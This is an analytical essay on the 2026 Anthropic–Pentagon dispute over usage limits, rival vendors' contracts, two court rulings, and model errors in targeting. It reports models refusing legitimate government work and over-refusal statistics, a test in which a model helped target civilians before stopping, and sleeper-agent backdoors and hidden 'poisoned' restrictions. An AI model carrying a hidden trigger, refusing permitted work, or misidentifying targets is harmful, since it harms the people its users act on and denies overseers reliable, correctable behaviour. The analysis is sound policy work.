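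Critics of the Pentagon conclude that a vendor can check the government only as long as the government tolerates it. The events of February partly support them. Anthropic's two limits held while the Pentagon was willing to buy on those terms, and the Pentagon removed the obstacle within days of deciding that it no longer was. xAI had reached a deal for classified use on 23 February, before Hegseth set his deadline, and OpenAI reached one on the day the deadline expired. The Pentagon could soon ask other vendors to do what Anthropic had declined to do, as far as their terms allowed.

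Still, the critics' claim is a little too strong. The government did not force Anthropic to change Claude or sign the clause, and Anthropic could challenge the penalties in court. The company also kept some bargaining power because it kept building models that officials wanted. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that the district court cites, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time. The Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk six weeks earlier.

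Anthropic therefore kept its freedom to refuse, but it suffered for refusing and had little power to stop the Pentagon from getting a similar capability elsewhere. Few other vendors could have withstood the same consequences. Anthropic has many civilian customers and could afford two lawsuits against the government at once, whereas a start-up that depends on a single Pentagon contract would have to give in or close. The trade associations also warned that technology companies might decide that selling to the government is not worth the risk, and the companies most likely to leave would be those with scruples about how it uses their products.

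### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February and said it had reached the deal the day before. It listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions like those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It said it had told the government that it opposed the designation.

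The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. It allows all lawful purposes, and prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a weapon, the clause does not apply to it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. The clause on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

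The first version of the surveillance clause also relied on existing law. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the Fourth Amendment and several statutes, orders and directives. That wording would not have resolved Amodei's objection to the government buying personal data.

OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the agreement on 2 March, after what Scientific American calls "massive internal and public backlash". The new language prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and records the Pentagon's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information. This is the clearest example in the published terms of a limit stricter than the law as the Pentagon reads it. It is broader in one way than Anthropic's limit, which covers only "mass" surveillance.

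The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap in the clause. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search purchased location records for a foreign agent, and the records include 200,000 Americans. The analyst can say none of the Americans was the target. Whether the model may then examine their movements depends on how the parties read the clause, and an official who wants to use the data will read it as allowing this.

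OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most useful restriction, since the NSA is among the agencies most likely to want bulk surveillance. But it does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI published from the revision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a contract term or an assurance given during the talks.

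According to OpenAI, the agreement also protects against later changes in the law, because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but uses that version to set testing requirements. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date. If the Pentagon issued a looser policy next year, its lawyers could argue that the new one applied. OpenAI would have the stronger argument if the rest of the contract clearly says that the old rules continue to apply, but it has not published the rest.

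Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal message that the press later published. He wrote this about a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business, before the revision, and his criticism undervalues the filters and security-cleared staff that OpenAI describes. OpenAI's limits are looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon follows them, which Anthropic could not do with its own.

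How much OpenAI can check depends on the information its filter receives. If an analyst asks the model to match phone records to the names of people who attended a protest, a filter can detect a request for surveillance but cannot easily determine whether the people are Americans, whether the agency bought the records or obtained them with a warrant, or whether a judge has approved the search. Cleared staff could ask about these facts, if their role allows it. OpenAI could end the contract over a breach, but it would have to learn of it and be willing to give up the business.

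The agreement also makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to understand. Michael had worried that troops could lose a model in an emergency, yet OpenAI provides its model through a cloud service with filters it controls, which gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps the contract contains unpublished promises of uninterrupted service. The Pentagon may also have cared more about securing the phrase "all lawful purposes" than about who could technically block a request.

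### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" supporting national security. The details come from The Information, a technology news site, and outlets that repeated its report, so they are less certain than terms published by Google or the Pentagon would be.

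Under the reported wording of Google's deal, the Pentagon should not use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks (eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)).

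Turner's criticism seems fair if the reports are accurate. Lawyers usually write "shall not" to forbid something, and "should not" can be read as advice. There is a good reason for the clause on filters, though. A filter designed for the public might block an intelligence officer who asks how a nerve agent spreads, just as commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the same clause could oblige Google to loosen a filter that was stopping an abuse, if the government's lawyers considered the use lawful.

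More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as some staff complained that the company was moving too quickly into classified military work. A larger protest in 2018 had helped end Google's part in Project Maven, but this time the company went ahead. After an internal ethics review, however, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A vendor can evidently still decline to build a particular weapon after giving up any say over how the military uses its general model.

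On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said the companies would deploy their technology on the department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". It gave no use limits and did not explain who would run the filters, whether the companies' staff would take part, or when a company could stop supplying its technology. xAI and OpenAI already had models in military use, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the new agreements extended that use to everyday operations.

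The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* supposes that the other seven companies accepted OpenAI's terms. Google's reported terms count against this guess, since OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they permit lawful use. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, how xAI's February deal differed, and whether OpenAI's February language still applied. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic.

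| Term | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, according to press reports | xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, in the Pentagon's release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use limits | Lawful purposes; no deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | Any lawful government purpose; "should not" wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | "Lawful operational use" |
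| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Classified networks | Classified networks |
| Who controls the filters | OpenAI | Google, which must help to adjust them at the government's request | Not given |
| Vendor's staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Help with adjusting the filters | Not given |
| Power to stop use | Can end the contract if the government breaks it | No veto over lawful operations | Not given |

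Microsoft's and Amazon's terms may matter more than their place in the last column suggests, because both run cloud services that can host other companies' models. A developer's limits on the use of its model could therefore depend on a contract it never signed, between the Pentagon and a cloud company. The Pentagon's release does not distinguish between companies that train leading models and companies that mostly sell chips or computing power.

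For the same reason, the eight suppliers may offer fewer real alternatives than they seem to. Nvidia is best known for chips and Oracle for databases and cloud computing, and, as Warren points out, Reflection had yet to release a model publicly. But for most work, the Pentagon needs only one adequate substitute on the same network to weaken a vendor's refusal, and it had several. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, which is sensible procurement whatever one thinks of the dispute.

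The new agreements may also have been a way to put pressure on Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push the company to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Each vendor that signs makes it harder for the next one to hold out. But in the first days of March, competition pushed OpenAI to seek a stricter limit. It had just taken over Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's staff and the public were comparing the two companies' terms. OpenAI went back to the Pentagon and got a limit on purchased data, which Amodei had used as his example of lawful surveillance when explaining his refusal.

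## March to December 2026: what the vendor could do, and what two courts decided

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had to explain in the lawsuits what it thought Anthropic could do to a model already running on military networks, and it later withdrew the central part of its first explanation. The two courts still reached opposite results.

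### Michael's memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March was the only risk analysis behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Because nobody can fully explain how such a model reaches its answers, he feared the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

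According to Michael, the risk was manageable at first and grew during the contract talks. He said it rose first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations, then when it became hostile in the press, and again when its leadership questioned a use of Claude while military operations were under way. These events changed Michael's opinion of the company but did not change its software.

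Michael was also the official negotiating the contract. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said in a declaration that a 2025 reorganisation had moved AI assessments to his office. Lin found no evidence that anyone had amended the regulations. After three months of arguing with a company, even an honest negotiator is poorly placed to judge whether it would commit sabotage.

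### What Anthropic could reach

Anthropic answered with declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The district court relied on them when it described Claude Gov as a static model whose risk scores stay with the customer. The court also relied on them when it said Anthropic cannot see the model in use, alter it or shut it down. According to the declarations, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before it enters service, comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to install the model.

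These facts rule out a remote shutdown. They also rule out drift as Michael described it, because new data does not change a static model. Such a model can still become outdated. For example, it may not recognise a vehicle that an enemy fields after its training, but that is a reason to want updates from the vendor.

Backdoors are harder to rule out. A backdoor can be a way into a system from outside, and the declarations deny that Anthropic has one. But it can also be a response trained into the weights. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained a model to insert security flaws when the prompt gave a particular year. That kind of backdoor works without any connection to the vendor, so Anthropic's lack of access to Claude Gov after delivery doesn't rule it out.

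The government offered no evidence against the declarations. Lawfare's Roger Parloff noted in his coverage of the 30 July hearing that both sides agreed Lin could decide the case on the written record, so no engineer had to testify at a trial. The declarations are therefore unrebutted, which is a little weaker than proven, since Kaplan and Ramasamy work for Anthropic. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks where Claude Gov is installed, so they were well placed to notice a link back to Anthropic. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim that the audit had found any.

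### What the government withdrew

The government's account changed within weeks. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. On 12 May the government's lawyers filed a letter in the D.C. Circuit updating statements in their brief and a declaration. In the California case, they eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic's lawyers called the abandoned claim "a demonstrably false premise", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

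Lin treated the change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Others were that Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in the years before. The lawyers may instead have dropped a mistake once they understood the technology, though Anthropic could have corrected it quickly if the Pentagon had asked before it acted.

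The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by training in a restriction that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Michael had mentioned an unapproved "vendor-side modification" in his memorandum, so the government did not invent this concern for the litigation. But it conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. OpenAI, Google and xAI could also train hidden behaviour into their models, and Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon did not trust it.

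A buyer who cannot fully inspect a product can reasonably worry about whether to trust it. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A supplier that can train refusals into its model is a more plausible source of hidden ones if it also has strong convictions about two of the model's uses.

On the other hand, Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and a saboteur would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic would have had more reason to hide a restriction if it had signed the "any lawful use" clause under threat while keeping the same convictions. Lin pointed out that signing could not have reassured officials if they feared secret changes whatever the contract said.

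### The health agency and the overseas operation

To show that the danger was real, the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that restrictions inside Claude had "on more than one occasion" stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also wrote that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform.

In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly raised the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved". Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency considered the limits malicious or even careless, or that it disliked the solution. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the appeals court counted refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

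The incident does show that a public agency with a legitimate task can meet an unexpected refusal and may need the vendor's help to get past it, which is roughly what a commander fears. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the commercial version. Unlike Claude Gov, that version has live safeguards that can intervene in a conversation, and Lin's findings do not establish whether a safeguard or the model's training stopped the prompts.

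The disagreement about the overseas operation began when the Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Michael declared that the executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude there. Anthropic denies this. Lin described the incident as a comment by one unnamed executive, after which Anthropic did nothing to stop the use. The appeals court described it as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited the use.

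The appeals court's account fits poorly with Michael's own memorandum, in which he wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If they did, officials had little reason to be uncertain about the contract, though they might have doubted that Anthropic would honour it. Even that doubt makes sense only for the next version of the model, since a vendor that disliked how the military used its model in January might train the one it delivers in June to behave differently.

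### Two statutes and a few different words

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Under that law, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it. Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018, using "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from these changes in wording.

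| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions under review | The Section 3252 designation, the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted, and the agencies' bans | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct that counts | Covert acts such as sabotage or hacking | Any manipulation of the product, including training it to refuse |
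| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the penalties | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Illegal, though the Pentagon may choose another vendor | The exclusion stands |

Lin held that a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary under Section 3252. Many suppliers of military software could slip an unwanted function into an update. She reasoned that if the defense secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust, the limits Congress put in the law would have no effect.

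Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees and discussed no alternatives in them. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to do so. The government replied that this would not be enough, because Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products. That is a good reason why a buyer might want an exclusion as well as a cancelled contract.

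But Michael had not made that argument in his memorandum, and Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules that stop contractors from giving barred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the Pentagon may have had a better case on this point than the one it recorded at the time.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so applies only when a supplier intends harm. The majority disagreed. It reasoned that the word does not always imply bad intent, and that the definition uses it twice, once for what a person does to the product and once for the effect on how the product works. National Law Review's *D.C.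 Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of why. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something.

The majority used Anthropic's own writing to show how far this training goes. Amodei had written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". He was explaining how to make a model safe, but the judges took it as evidence that the company could shape what the Pentagon receives in ways that go well beyond a list of forbidden tasks. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

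The majority is right that motive matters little to the people who depend on the system. If an interceptor fails to launch, the crew is in the same danger whether or not the engineers who caused the refusal were acting on principle. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk without any intent to sabotage.

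The problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. Leading developers train their models to decline some tasks, and OpenAI says it runs filters on its Pentagon service, which could block incoming requests. Under the majority's definition, a secretary who fell out with OpenAI could call those filters a supply chain risk too. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, makes this complaint in its title and adds that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had joined the brief that technology associations filed in support of Anthropic.

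A secretary who uses Section 4713 must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much this protects a vendor depends on how closely judges examine those findings. The majority was inclined to defer, concluding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

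The same three judges had shown this attitude in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order, in which they described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported. If nobody can predict exactly what a model will do, someone has to decide how much uncertainty the armed forces should accept, and the majority left that decision to a secretary who answers to an elected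 president. But the same uncertainty exists with every vendor's model, so it does not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only one.

### Retaliation and notice

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties, and the government then had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway.

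Lin found plenty of evidence for the first stage. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced the designation, and Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons it was dangerous. Yet the private emails between the two sides had remained courteous. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while praising the product. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

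The D.C. Circuit majority found instead that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin was judging a much wider set of measures, so the two findings only partly conflict. The evidence of retaliation is strong for the President's order and for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which both went far beyond military software. It is weaker for an exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the refusal alone could plausibly explain. There is some evidence of retaliation even for that exclusion, because the same officials were acting in the same few days and Michael had written that the press coverage raised the risk.

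Section 4713 lets a secretary act before notifying the supplier if there is an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth declared that there was. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its opening brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. It could then ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon had answered by early June. The majority held that this process was fair.

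Lin saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when a new version of Claude enters service and could have heard Anthropic's reply before acting on a fear about future versions. Hegseth had also ordered the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 18 August that the Pentagon should have notified the Chinese company Hesai and heard its objections before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Five weeks later, a panel of the same court allowed the Pentagon to exclude an American company before hearing its objections, though under a statute that expressly permits delay.

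### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the panel's third member and an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented over the reach of the 2018 law. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed some evidence of bad faith. Under the majority's reading, she wrote in her dissent, a contractor in Anthropic's position must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She could not accept that Congress intended this. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is an American company that built its safety restrictions openly, as MeriTalk reports.

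Henderson's point about openness is strong, because a customer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else. The majority has a partial answer, because nobody can list in advance everything a model's training will lead it to refuse. Anthropic can be fully open about its principles and still deliver a model that declines a task neither side foresaw. That answer supports careful testing and a right to reject the product, but it is a weaker justification for labelling the supplier a national security risk, the step she objected to.

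### What neither court decided

In the September ruling, the majority let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. It did not order Anthropic to supply a model without limits or forbid vendors to train refusals into the models they sell. The decision was narrower than Michael suggested afterwards when he wrote on X that soldiers could now rest easier, because no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", as MeriTalk reports.

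Lin did not give Anthropic control either. She began her preliminary ruling in March, which a forum user reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by saying that the case "touches on an important public debate". In her final judgment, she left that debate to others. The Pentagon can buy from a vendor that accepts "any lawful use", and Anthropic has no right to keep its two limits in a contract that the Pentagon does not want. Neither outcome depended on whether the military may search Americans' purchased location records in bulk, or whether Claude can reliably choose a target.

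Under both rulings, Anthropic and the Pentagon may each refuse a sale on the other's terms. The courts differ over what else the government may do to a company that refuses. For now, civilian agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work for commercial customers. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

Lin's ruling may also protect vendors less than it appears to. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic won on the agencies' bans because the government had acted to punish speech and had given no warning. A later administration that gave notice, used neutral language and cited only the contract dispute would be much harder to defeat in court, even if its motive was the same.

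### The appeals still open

On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests, and generally only when a panel's ruling conflicts with earlier decisions or raises a question of exceptional importance. Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions.

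That argument is hard to accept. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to hear challenges to exclusions under Section 4713, so no other appeals court can interpret "manipulate" differently in that section. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the panel's definition will apply to every company that sells software to the government.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence of the judges' willingness to overrule a panel than of the merits of this dispute. The request was still pending when he published his analysis on 20 November.

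If the full court rehears the case, it could adopt Henderson's reading of the law and cancel the exclusion. It could also fault only the lack of notice. It could then send the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as happened in the Hesai case, and Anthropic would remain excluded despite its win while officials redid the procedure.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule, which it has now done. An appeal from the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, but it is unclear whether the government has filed one. If Anthropic eventually won both cases, it could compete for Pentagon work again, but the Pentagon could still choose a vendor that accepts its terms.

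## Summer and autumn 2026: whether government control makes malfunction less likely

Michael and the D.C. Circuit majority both feared that Claude might not work when soldiers needed it. This fear of malfunction would remain even if nobody in government ever gave an abusive order. Whether the government should deal with malfunctions alone depends on how well it and the vendor can each find, stop and repair a fault.

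### A water tanker that looks like a rocket launcher

Suppose the Army runs a static model on a classified network to label vehicles in drone pictures. Analysts review the labels, and a commander decides what to attack. In one desert province, the model mistakes 8 percent of water tankers for rocket launchers, because both are long trucks with something large on the back.

A fault like this can easily get through testing. Suppose a test team shows the model 100 launchers and 100 tankers. It recognises 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 8 of the tankers, so 92 percent of its alerts are correct. If the province has 20 launchers and 2,000 tankers, the model will, at the same rates, flag 19 launchers and 160 tankers, and only about 11 percent of its alerts will be correct.

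If the vendor plays no part after delivery, the person most likely to notice the fault is an analyst who knows the province and sees that the "launchers" keep stopping at wells. But each analyst sees only a few alerts, so the pattern may go unnoticed unless somebody collects the mistakes in one place.

Once the commander knows about the fault, they can stop it quickly by switching the model off or by having the surrounding software hold back every "launcher" label until an analyst has checked the picture. Wei and Shu propose that the state own this software and keep the means to return to an earlier version of the model. Reverting helps only if the earlier version could tell the two trucks apart.

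Finding the cause is harder. Pentagon engineers can test the model on hundreds of pictures and may discover that it fails when the sun is low. But they cannot see the training data, so they may never learn that it contained almost no tankers. If the model is closed, they probably have neither the right nor the skill to retrain it, and the analysts keep checking labels by hand until the Army buys something else. If the weights are open, a contractor can retrain the model on pictures of tankers. The Army then has to retest everything the model does before replacing the old copy, because the retraining may have changed how the model handles other vehicles.

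Now suppose the vendor is involved. The analyst still notices the fault and the commander still stops it, so little changes in the first few hours. But the Army can then send the vendor a description of the fault, with unclassified pictures that reproduce it. The vendor's engineers can search the training data for the cause and check whether a mining company has complained about the same trucks. They train a replacement, and the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it. The vendor can also warn other customers who have the same model.

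The vendor's help is therefore most valuable for diagnosis and retraining, but a vendor may play down an embarrassing fault or serve larger civilian customers before the military. It may also offer its next general model instead of a narrow repair, and that model will have its own faults.

A vendor cannot help fix a fault it never hears about. In the California case, an Anthropic executive declared that, apart from the talks over usage limits, the company had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers on Claude's performance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's lawyers used this to show that the Pentagon had been satisfied. But every language model makes mistakes, so a vendor that hears only praise is probably not hearing about many of them.

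### What keeping the vendor at a distance prevents

A vendor with a live connection to a military system can break it by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An army whose targeting model accepted automatic updates could suffer a similar failure. Attackers can also exploit the connection. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and used it to break into several US government agencies.

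The government guards against both dangers by controlling the network and installation. Nobody outside the government can push an untested change or cut off a working copy, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor's offices can't reach the battlefield systems from there. The attacker could still tamper with the next version before delivery, so the Pentagon would have to catch the change in testing.

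Claude Gov already had these protections while Anthropic was a supplier, because it ran where Anthropic could not reach it and the Pentagon tested each version before use. The government gets the protection by isolating the model, and it can still share failure reports with the company that built it. Sharing reports carries some risk, since a spy at the vendor could learn which trucks the Army cannot recognise. Security-cleared engineers who work inside the government's network reduce that risk but do not remove it.

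Isolating a model delays fixes. A vendor that runs a model in its own cloud can correct a fault for every user in an afternoon, although it can introduce one just as fast. A static model keeps its fault until a replacement arrives, and every copy makes the same mistake in the meantime. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of public release would shorten the wait but leave testers less time to find errors such as misidentified trucks.

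### How often current models pick the wrong target

The tanker example is invented, but published tests suggest that current models make worse mistakes. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and whose customers include parts of the US government, tested models from eight developers on hypothetical targeting tasks. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. OpenAI's models were among the best but still made errors, and Anthropic's did worst.

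One task used satellite pictures of a school in Minab, Iran, where an American strike killed more than 100 children on the first day of the 2026 war. Many of the models identified the school as a military objective, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often than any other. In another task, with artificial drone images, the same model helped pick out four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. Claude refused to continue only after simulated explosives had struck them, saying it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner".

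Anthropic answered that the test measured image recognition and not Claude's competence in a real operation, which is a fair limit on the result. Vals also used hypothetical cases, and the error count is hard to interpret without knowing how human analysts would do on the same images. Still, the result supports what Amodei told the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, though it reflects poorly on his own product. It also counts against relying on trained refusals for safety, because Vals found "few guardrails" that would keep the leading models out of such weapons.

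Reports from the war itself are less certain. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), unnamed sources describe a report, produced using AI, that circulated in the US military that spring. They say it wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that the military began to plan a response. If the sources are right, the model's error nearly caused an incident between two nuclear powers, although no AI controlled a weapon. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not help much if the human is acting on a false report.

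The Minab strike may be another case. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan's newsletter campaigns against the administration, and his headline goes further than his evidence. He lists old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. If that list is accurate, a better model might not have prevented the strike, because a model that reads an old image correctly can still be wrong about what is there today. The vendor could not have fixed that, since the military chooses the images and employs the people who check them.

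Speed makes checking harder. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can confirm them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the tanker example, a single analyst with an hour to review 179 alerts has about 20 seconds for each.

### What else changes when refusals go

A government that controls a model completely may want to remove its refusals, and the public versions of leading models refuse many military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might consider unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4 percent of the questions, and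 Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39 percent. The veterans picked questions likely to cause refusals, and vendors adapt their models for military customers, so the figures do not describe Claude Gov or OpenAI's Pentagon service. They suggest that Anthropic's public model was far from the most likely to refuse.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. They altered the weights of one of the company's models to suppress refusals and measured the effect on its other abilities. The table gives some of their results, from the unaltered model to the most heavily altered one.

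| Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tests | Average change on general tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0% | Starting point | Starting point |
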